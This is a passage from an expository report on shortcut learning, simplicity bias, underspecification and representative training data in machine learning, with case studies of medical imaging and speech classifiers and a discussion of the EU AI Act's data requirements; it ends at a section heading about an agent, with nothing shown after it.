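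Experiments more recent than those on ResNet-50 and BERT give a mixed picture. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) examines large language models fine-tuned with different seeds. It illustrates the problem with two runs that each score 60% but agree on only 20% of individual predictions, the lowest agreement possible with those scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) releases 45 new training runs of the Pythia language models, so researchers can now compare ten seeds at each of five sizes.

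In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-word probabilities differ between language models trained with different random seeds. The models became more similar early in training and then diverged. The larger models later became more similar again, but the smaller ones never did. Larger models may therefore depend less on the seed than D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest. However, the measured similarity is an average over words, and the models agreed less on rare words than on frequent ones. Similar probabilities on ordinary text also don't guarantee similar behaviour under a stress test.

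Models can behave similarly even when they differ internally. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared how copies of the smallest Pythia model handle words with several meanings. The copies improved in much the same way during training, but the components most involved were in different layers. The largest model in the PolyPythias collection has 410 million parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and few could afford to train a frontier model ten times to see what the seed changes.

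### Why simple features win

Chance is a poor explanation for why the network in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues sorted stars and moons by position. The network was fully connected, so each unit in its first layer had a separate weight for every pixel. Such a unit can detect white pixels in a particular corner with one weighted sum, but the network would have to learn the outline of a star separately for each place where a star might appear. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over the picture, would not have learned this shortcut. Since the pictures would have been the same, the inductive bias here came from the network's design.

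Standard training tends to find simple rules. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and many had used it to explain why neural networks do so well on held-out data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined it precisely and looked for its drawbacks. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight cuts it takes to separate the classes using that feature. One cut is enough if every positive example has a value above zero and every negative example has a value below, while classes that alternate in five bands along the line need four.

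Each example in Shah and colleagues' main synthetic dataset consists of 50 numbers. The first separates the classes with one threshold and each of the other 49 with four, so any one of them is enough for a perfect score. Shah and colleagues tested which numbers a trained network used by shuffling a number's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label. When they shuffled the first number, performance fell to chance. When they shuffled all 49 others at once, neither performance nor the network's confidence changed. Networks still reached 100% when the first number was missing from the data, so they were able to learn from the other 49.

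The result was the same with images. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four well-known image networks reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the photographs did not change their answers. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

Shah and colleagues also proved the effect for a network with a single hidden layer, on data where separating the classes takes one cut along one input number or two cuts along another. Along the number that needs two cuts, one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. Roughly, this means that early in training, a small increase in that number's weight barely reduces the error. Increasing the weight on the other number reduces the error immediately, and the error is nearly gone before the weight on the harder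 number has moved far from its random starting value.

A further experiment fits neither of the two causes that D'Amour and colleagues give. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so it could predict only 95% of the labels, while every complex feature could still predict all of them. They tried six network sizes and searched over the main training settings. The networks got 94% to 95% of held-out examples right, and shuffling the noisy feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. So training produced networks that relied on the simple feature, even though the complex features were better predictors on the training distribution itself. A user would have seen a good held-out score and had no sign that a perfect one was possible.

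All these datasets were purpose-built, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the results hold more widely. Their explanation of real failures also depends on the hypothesis that spurious features tend to be simple. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, plausibly describe background textures, colour casts and watermarks as simple spurious features. But *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites work in which models took shortcuts that were no easier to learn than the relevant features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They provide one, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

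### How far the bias goes

Some later work also finds evidence of the bias on more natural data. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) extracted features from a ResNet-50 and found that the more complex ones generally had less influence on its output, a pattern that emerged during training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on textures came to rely on a few coarse patterns of light and dark across different random seeds.

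Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in which networks with random, untrained weights already show it, which would mean that it comes from the network's design rather than its training. The optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, in simplified networks. Gradient descent learns the components of the solution one at a time, strongest first, while the idealised Muon learns them all at the same speed and so loses this form of the bias. This does not necessarily stop a model from learning shortcuts, since earlier work cited in the paper suggests that faster learning may increase reliance on spurious features.

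What counts as "simple" also depends on the network. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) shows that a network may be unable to learn a feature that a single cut could separate if the feature lies in a direction to which the network's design is insensitive. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the pictures of digits and vehicles and finds networks that do use the vehicle photographs. Its method treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features. Shah and colleagues' result therefore describes what the usual training methods produce, but other methods can find other solutions.

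The most useful refinement concerns the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, imagine someone who has to transmit the labels of N examples in as few bits as possible, by first sending a model and then whatever the receiver needs to reconstruct the labels with it. Leaving out a part that is the same for every model, the expected length is

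L(p) + N × d(p)

L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model p, and d(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because p predicts less well than the best possible model. The hypothesis is that training finds roughly the model with the smallest total.

Suppose a simple shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and costs 0.3 extra bits per label. A model that uses only the relevant features takes 5,000 bits and costs 0.1. A third model uses everything, including faint signs of where each example came from, and takes 50,000 bits but costs nothing extra. (The figures are invented.)

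| Examples | Simple shortcut | Relevant features only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 bits | 6,000 bits | 50,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 31,000 bits | 15,000 bits | 50,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 301,000 bits | 105,000 bits | 50,000 bits |

The relevant features give the shortest total length between 20,000 and 450,000 examples. The simple shortcut gives the shortest total below that range, and the model that uses every feature does above it, though that model may fail on examples from a new source. More data can therefore lead the learner to drop one shortcut and later adopt another. If two models predict equally well, however, the term with N is the same for both, so the simpler model has the shorter total at every sample size.

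Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, in which networks had to tell whether the digit was below or above five. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable feature, and a watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns was a complex one. They report that the networks switched features in the predicted order as the amount of data grew. For a real dataset, nobody knows in advance how complex each feature is, so the theory explains why more data may help or harm, but a user can't predict from it which will happen.

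### Training models to be different

If every run has the same bias, retraining with new seeds will miss alternatives that fit just as well. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge this and call their method conservative. Language models can show similar agreement when programmers give them incomplete instructions. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that for 50% to 73% of the incomplete tasks in one benchmark, all ten programs a model wrote behaved indistinguishably. The instructions are incomplete here rather than the training data, but in both cases agreement between runs is poor evidence that only one interpretation was possible.

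Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models together and add a penalty to the training loss to make them differ. The penalty uses each model's input gradient, which shows how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For every pair of models, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients. It is zero when the gradients are at right angles, which means that a small input change in the direction that most affects one model's output has no effect on the other's.

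Models can satisfy this penalty trivially if each responds to a different handful of pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore use unlabelled images to estimate how natural images vary, and add a second penalty for sensitivity to any other kind of variation.

The method was tested on collages of four small pictures, each from a different image collection, with a handwritten digit as one of the four. In training, all four pictures matched the label, but at test time only one still did. Models trained in the ordinary way used only the digit.

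| Picture that still matches the label | Ordinary training | Best of eight deliberately different models | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | about 50% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | about 50% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

The third column shows results after a final round of training in which each model sees only the parts of the images most relevant to it. The upper bound comes from training on data in which only that picture matches the label. The clothing model slightly exceeded it, presumably by chance. Before the final round, the eight models had an average best accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 71.9% for 1,024 models with only the first penalty.

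Teney and colleagues propose counting the different low-error models that can be trained this way, as a sign of how underspecified a task is. Two such models are enough to prove that the held-out score cannot identify the right one, but larger counts are harder to interpret. In the collages, four models were enough to cover the four pictures, but the method worked with up to 24, about the number of independent ways the images varied. The additional models divided the pictures into finer features, so the count does not equal the number of meaningful ways to solve the task. Teney and colleagues leave properly testing this measure to later work. Failing to find a second model would also prove little, because the search might have missed it.

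Teney and colleagues also applied the method to a benchmark for recognising tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. In the benchmark's original experiments, a network trained with ten different seeds had varied widely in accuracy at new hospitals. They took one of these trained networks and retrained only its last step, which combines the network's features into an answer. Ordinary retraining gave 68.4% accuracy at the test hospital, with almost no variation between seeds. The best of twelve deliberately different versions of the last step reached 81.6%, so the network had already extracted useful features that its last step had left unused.

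To pick that version, however, they needed to know how each one scored at the test hospital. They could not identify it from scores on data like the training data, or from scores at another new hospital, where a different version did best. A small sample was enough, because accuracy on 1% of the test hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.999 with accuracy on the full set. Someone at the new hospital would still have to label those images.

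## What would representative data be, and would they be enough?

The word "representative" has no agreed definition, and its meanings support different claims about a model. For example, many people would call the images that Teney and colleagues needed from the test hospital representative because they came from the place where the model would be used.

### Four meanings of the word

Kruskal and Mosteller (1979), in *Representative sampling*, identified six ways people use the word "representative". One is as praise, where a writer calls the data representative without giving a reason. Another, which they recommended, treats the word as vague until a description of the sampling method makes it exact. The other four uses have content of their own.

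| Meaning | Requirement | What it supports about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Every case in the population has a known chance of selection | Its accuracy on the whole population, within a margin one can calculate |
| Miniature | Chosen attributes, such as age and sex, have the same proportions as in the population | Its average accuracy on the population, if the sample doesn't differ in other ways that matter |
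| Coverage | Every relevant kind of case occurs, in any proportion | Its accuracy on each kind, given enough cases |
| Typical examples | Each case resembles the average or ideal member of a group | Its behaviour on ordinary cases |

In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the idea of a representative sample to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær, who argued in the 1890s that a partial survey could stand in for a full count. He hoped that a sample that matched the population in the ways people could check would also match it in all other ways. Chasalow and Levy explain that no sample can match the population in every way. Nobody can check every variable, all the combinations of variables would have to match too, and a perfect miniature of the population would have to contain a miniature of itself.

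Random selection favors no attribute, including those nobody has thought of, so there is no need to check each one. A single draw can still be lopsided, but we can use probability theory to limit how far off it is likely to be. A miniature, which is built to match the population on chosen attributes, is reliably representative only for those attributes and others that correlate with them. For example, we can safely estimate the average length of people's right arms by choosing people with average left arms. But a collection of photographs with the right proportions of men and women may still have the wrong mix of cameras.

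Of the kinds of data called representative, typical examples give the least support for general conclusions. In 1929 Helen and Robert Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, a town they had chosen to be "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". Many readers took the study as a portrait of the country, although the Lynds had left the town's Black residents out of their results.

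Machine learning researchers use all these meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, examined 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading conference in 2021. They found the idea of coverage in 61% of the papers and that of a miniature in 14%, while 9% claimed representativeness without justifying it.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also compared the two ideas in an experiment. They trained linear models on census records of working people in California, 195,665 in all, to predict income from age, education, hours worked and six other attributes. Some models were trained on a miniature that matched the Californian proportions of age, sex and race, and others on a coverage sample of the same size, 31,306 people, which favoured people with unusual combinations of attributes. The miniature did better on other Californians, with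 a mean squared error of 0.792 against 0.832, and did almost as well as the full training data, which was five times as large. But the coverage sample gave better predictions in 41 of the 50 other places tested, which were the remaining 49 states and Puerto Rico. Its predictions were 4% better on average across all 50.

The better sample therefore depends on where people will use the model. This was a simple model with nine inputs. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also warn that coverage sampling doesn't always help minorities, because it finds them only if their records differ from the majority's in ways the sampling method can measure.

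### Carrying a score over to use

A held-out score measures accuracy only on the distribution the test cases came from, so it predicts accuracy in use only if those cases represent the ones the model will be used on. Suppose a model is right for 95% of hospital patients but only 70% of patients who see a family doctor, whose illness is usually at an earlier stage. If the test set has four hospital patients for every family doctor's patient, the model scores 90%. In a service with the reverse proportions, it is right 75% of the time. Someone who knew both accuracies and the new proportions could have calculated the 75% in advance, so a test set that covers both groups in the wrong proportions can still be used to predict accuracy when the right proportions are known.

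Data can lose this connection through selection. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a review of medical machine learning studies with American patients, in which 71% used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York and 34 states contributed no patients. In surveys, people who decline to answer may differ from those who respond.

Merging datasets can cause a problem even when each one is a fair sample of its own source. If the images of ill patients come from one hospital and those of healthy patients from another, every difference between the hospitals' scanners predicts the diagnosis. Some COVID-19 datasets had this problem.

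Labels may also record a past decision instead of the fact to be predicted. If a bank's files show whom earlier staff judged creditworthy, a model trained on them learns to predict those judgements, including their prejudices, even if the files are complete. In Fraunhofer's *Understanding the Why and How of Trustworthy AI*, Ute Schmid lists recorded discrimination as a defect in training data. She adds that even experts disagree about the right answer for some labels, such as the characteristics of a tumour.

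Finally, populations change. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, whose early symptoms lost much of their predictive value as the virus mutated. A model can also cause the change, for instance when a government bases its lockdown policy on an epidemic forecast.

Chasalow and Levy describe an older dispute of this kind. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard rate for two thirds of the standard benefit. They defended this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources, and claimed that the difference in mortality was permanent. Their opponents replied that figures from so soon after slavery could not represent future mortality. They also argued that equal treatment was a right regardless of the figures, and a more representative sample could not have answered that argument.

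### The subgroup that disappears in the total

Even a perfectly random test set can conceal a serious failure. Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases, except in a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population, where it is right in only 60%. Its total accuracy is

0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 60% = 94.65%

The subgroup lowers the overall score by 0.35 percentage points. With 10,000 test cases, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, so nobody could notice the drop from the score.

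The same 10,000 cases include about 100 members of the subgroup. Scoring them separately will give a result near 60%, with a margin of about 14 points by Hoeffding's inequality, which is enough to show that something is wrong. A test set of 1,000 cases would include only about ten members, and the margin would be 43 points. Deliberately collecting more members improves coverage, but the dataset then no longer matches the population's proportions. Chasalow and Levy note that some researchers therefore call a dataset representative when it contains equal numbers from each group of users, although such a dataset is not a miniature of the population if the groups differ in size.

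In the census data, Native Americans make up 0.9% of the Californian records, so a test set of 39,133 people contains about 350 of them. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard could examine the group because the census records race. A hidden subgroup is one that nobody has recorded, perhaps patients who had to lie down for their X-ray. In the example above, the model makes about 535 errors in 10,000 cases, and 40 of those errors are in the subgroup. To find the subgroup, someone reading all the errors would have to notice what those 40 had in common. Training methods that aim for good accuracy in every group usually don't help, since most of them require data on who belongs to which group.

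Shortcuts create subgroups of this kind. In the skin lesion example, the watermark rule misclassifies every malignant lesion without a watermark and every benign lesion with one. Together these make up 5% of the clinic's photographs, but nobody would think to count them separately unless they already suspected the watermark.

### Why nobody can cover every case

Covering every kind of case would avoid such surprises, but the number of kinds grows too fast with the number of attributes. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A test set of 10,000 cases contains fewer than 1% of them. Even if all combinations were equally common, a random sample would need about 15 million cases on average to include each one at least once. Measuring accuracy within each combination, at 100 cases apiece, would take more than 100 million cases. In real data, some combinations are much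 rarer than others, and the rarest might never turn up.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard met the problem on a small scale when they matched their miniature on only three attributes. Two sexes, nine categories of race and three age bands already gave 54 groups, and with a finer division some groups would have had too few people. They also cite an attempt to balance ImageNet's pictures of people, in which the developers could balance only one attribute at a time for the same reason.

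Most problems do not need full coverage, however. If a model's errors depend on no more than two attributes at a time, covering every pair is enough. Twenty binary attributes form 190 pairs with four combinations each, or 760 in total. Each test case covers 190 of these, so a small, well-chosen test set can include them all. But this assumes that the model's errors depend only on pairs, and nobody can list all the attributes of a photograph.

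### A perfect sample of a misleading population

Even if someone solved all these problems and obtained a perfect random sample, or records of the entire population, the data would reproduce any spurious correlation that exists in the population, and a model could still learn to rely on it. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

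*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a method that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma directly to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

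A held-out test could not have caught this. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% die if they go home. A model trained on records of patients who received intensive care correctly predicts 5%, and 5% of those in the held-out records do die. But if doctors use the model as intended and send asthmatic patients home because of its prediction, the death rate rises to 20% and the link between asthma and survival no longer holds.

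Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. The project's members rejected the networks as too risky. They knew how to correct the asthma problem, for instance by removing that feature, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned a similar pattern for them. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

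Caruana and colleagues later returned to data from the project, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a model whose separate parts a person can inspect as graphs. It again treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, and did the same with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that earlier or more intensive care explained these two as well, but had not confirmed it. The model also predicted lower risk for patients without a recorded result for one blood test, probably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look healthy.

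Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) said in a lecture that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers to use but needs correction before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer can expect asthmatic patients to keep receiving intensive care and wants to know how they fare with it.

One can fairly call the sample unrepresentative, because the decision concerns what would happen to patients treated at home, while the records show what happened to people under the care they actually received. But better sampling doesn't solve the problem. None of the 46 features records the treatment, so someone had to know how hospitals treat asthmatic patients before they could describe the right population. To sample that population, doctors would have to send asthmatic patients home and count the deaths. Caruana and colleagues note that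 changing or randomising patients' care to get better data is usually unethical.

### Can anyone check representativeness from the data?

Nobody can tell from a dataset alone whether it is representative, because that depends on how well it matches the population it is supposed to represent. One measure of the match, the Wasserstein distance, treats two distributions as piles of earth and is the work needed to turn one into the other, so it can't be calculated without knowing both. More generally, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) holds that people cannot demonstrate that a sample represents a population if they don't know how the population is distributed.

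Even with a description of the population, a partial check can mislead. Suppose half the population are women and half are smokers, with smoking equally common in both sexes. A sample of non-smoking women and smoking men, in equal numbers, matches both proportions but contains no women who smoke. Unlike its match to the population, a sample's diversity can be calculated from the sample alone, but the calculation uses categories that someone has listed, so it can't reveal a category missing from the list.

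The missing information can come from a census, a hospital's admission records or knowledge of how people collected the data. Chasalow and Levy recount that in 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman proposed speaking of a representative method instead of a representative sample. A well-documented random draw can justify a level of confidence that inspecting the resulting data cannot. But it requires access to the whole population, so it can't be used to sample next year's patients.

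Unlabelled data from the place of use help with part of the problem. A hospital that compares its new scans with the training scans may discover that they came from different scanners. But without diagnoses for the new scans, it cannot tell whether the same signs still indicate the same disease.

Another difficulty is deciding what to compare. *Sample representation in the social sciences* argues that a representative sample is one balanced on all relevant features. This standard is sensible for survey designers who know which features matter. In machine learning, people often hope that the model will find the relevant features, but they would need to know those features already to check whether the data are representative.

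Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard conclude that it is practically impossible to guarantee that data are representative when people don't fully understand the population or have many attributes to consider. They recommend stating the purpose, the target population and the sampling method, then testing on several datasets and monitoring the model in use.

### Representative data as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires representative data for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, training, validation and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", judged against the system's intended purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the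 system will be used. Developers must account for the system's particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting as far as that purpose requires.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that fall under EU safety legislation. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, these dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 10 is in Section 2.

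The article doesn't say whether "representative" means a random sample, a miniature or coverage. But it sensibly ties the word to a purpose and a setting, since a dataset can suit one use and not another. It also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, information the data cannot supply.

None of the article's paragraphs requires anyone to check which features the trained model relies on. Even if the pneumonia records had been relevant, representative of hospital patients and almost free of errors, a model would still have learned that asthma lowers the risk. The article does require an examination for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. That examination might have caught the problem if someone involved had known that asthmatic patients went straight to intensive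 care.

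## Which published systems were found to rely on the wrong features?

People noticed the asthma pattern because one method in the pneumonia project produced rules they could read. An image classifier produces no such rules, so researchers who suspect that it uses the wrong features have to test it by experiment, much as Pfungst did. They have documented a few of these investigations in enough detail to follow.

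### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays also works at hospitals that supplied none of its training images. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. The labelling also differed, because the software used for Mount Sinai's images counted cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

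A network trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two places combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on the held-out images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone.

The combined score can exceed both separate scores because AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In the combined test set, about 74% of these pairs match a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free image from the NIH, so a model can rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. In nearly all the other pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and a rule based only on the hospital gets half of those right. Its AUC should therefore be about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 in a check they added after outside reviewers had seen their analysis.

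A second network, trained to identify the hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark the left or right side of the body, but the network could usually identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

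This shows that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each place. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the two places.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
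|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network scored higher on held-out images from the training hospitals when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia. It did about as well on images from Indiana when the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, but significantly worse there when the rates differed. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the Indiana scores are too imprecise to compare with each other.

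The shortcut certainly inflated the original network's held-out score, but it did not clearly make the network perform worse elsewhere. The network's AUC in Indiana was 0.815, higher than that of networks trained only on data from the NIH (0.725) or only on data from Mount Sinai (0.756), although with 39 cases the difference could be due to chance.

A model can rely on the wrong features even at the hospital where it was trained. A network correctly identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues found out how the network distinguished the two groups only when they looked through the images. The emergency department had scanners from a different manufacturer, and its images were archived with light and dark reversed.

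### COVID-19 and the markers on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that their networks accurately detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, observed that many of these groups had combined COVID-19 images from one source with images of other patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks the same way, using 408 COVID-19 X-rays collected from scientific publications and websites, and X-rays of other patients from the NIH.

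The networks did very well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because both classes came from one region. These networks also did well on held-out Spanish images and poorly on the first collection.

A model can score lower elsewhere for reasons other than relying on the wrong features. Images chosen for publication may show the disease more plainly, whereas the Spanish images were labelled from laboratory tests, and some patients labelled positive had lungs that looked normal. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and simpler models had the same gap.

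To find out what the networks used, the researchers made heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the left-right markers, the edges of the image or arrows that someone had drawn on it. To check, the researchers swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the COVID-19 image and rose about a millionfold for the other, enough to turn odds of 1,000 to 1 against into 1,000 to 1 in favour. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the COVID-19 image's odds as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the other image's odds more.

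In the COVID-19 images, the patients' shoulders tended to be at the upper edge. Moving the shoulders to the upper corners in an image of a patient without COVID-19 raised the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 about 700-fold. All these changes in odds were measured on individual images, so they show that the networks responded to markers and shoulders but not how strongly they responded on average.

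The data did contain genuine signs of the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make X-rays from one class resemble those from the other, the network changed the markers and borders, but also made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect. They conclude that genuine signs account for only a minority of their classifiers' performance. This estimate is less secure than the result of the swapping test, because it depends on the assumption that shortcuts explain all of the performance lost on the data from Spain and some of what remained.

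### Ink around a mole

Zech's and DeGrave's groups both built networks modelled on published ones. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) instead reports a test of a neural network approved for sale in Europe as a medical device. The network was designed to recognise melanoma and trained on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin growths. The suspected feature was surgical ink, which D'Amour and colleagues use as an example of structural failure.

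The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of which were melanomas, both with and without marks from a violet surgical pen. They also made a third set of images by cropping out the ink. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Images | Melanomas recognised | Benign moles classified as melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
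| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

This case gives cleaner evidence than the others, because the first two sets showed the same moles and differed mainly in the ink. More than half of the benign moles became false alarms. The AUC showed little of this harm, falling only from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink tended to raise the scores of both melanomas and benign moles. Most melanomas still ranked above most benign moles, but many benign moles now scored above the threshold for a warning.

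The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common in the training images of melanomas. They also got fewer false alarms from the cropped images than from the images that never had ink. Something else around the moles may have raised the scores, or a closer view may have helped. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Diagnosing illness from silence

Some researchers hope to diagnose depression, dementia or Parkinson's disease from speech recordings. An earlier study detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of the recordings in one collection, the Pitt corpus. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same problem in five other collections. They used software to remove the speech, joined the remaining audio and trained a standard classifier on it. They also trained classifiers on the full recordings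 and on only the first second, which often contains no speech from the patient.

The table gives their results with features from wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model. For each class, an F1 score combines how often the classifier is right when it picks that class with the share of the class's members it finds. The weighted F1 score is the average of these scores, weighted by class size, and a perfect score is 1.

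| Collection | To be predicted | Speakers | First second | Full recording | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (a speech disorder) | 15 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 128 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

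Jouaiti and Ma repeated this with two other sets of features. Without noise reduction, silence did at least as well as the full recording in eight of the fifteen comparisons. None of the eight came from the two Parkinson's collections.

Some of the high scores mean less than they seem to. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of the 275 participants were not depressed, so a classifier that always answers "not depressed" would have a weighted F1 of about 0.66. Several scores for this collection are close to that, and 0.74 is not far above it. The TORGO test set contained only about three of the 15 speakers. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted the place of recording instead of a diagnosis. Their score of 0.89 shows that a classifier can recognise the place from silence, which could become a shortcut if patients and healthy people were recorded in different places.

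The NeuroVoz result is harder to explain, because the dataset's two groups are nearly equal in size and, according to its protocol, everyone was recorded in the same conditions with the same equipment. Models given only the silence still scored between 0.65 and 0.71, depending on the features, when guessing would score about 0.5. Nobody has identified the cue. It might be medically relevant, since pauses contain breathing, which an illness could alter.

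Jouaiti and Ma tried to trace the cue in TORGO. An attribution method indicated that features related to loudness mattered most, and loudness depends partly on where the microphone is. They adjusted all the recordings to the same average loudness, but the classifier trained on silence still scored 0.92.

These experiments show that the recordings contain cues other than speech, but not that a classifier trained on full recordings uses them. Zech and colleagues needed their experiment with altered pneumonia rates to show that kind of reliance. Jouaiti and Ma accept that they have not shown that such cues account for all the performance. However, classifiers trained on only the first second scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on full recordings, so what they learned from that second also worked on the rest.

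### An agent that runs past the coin

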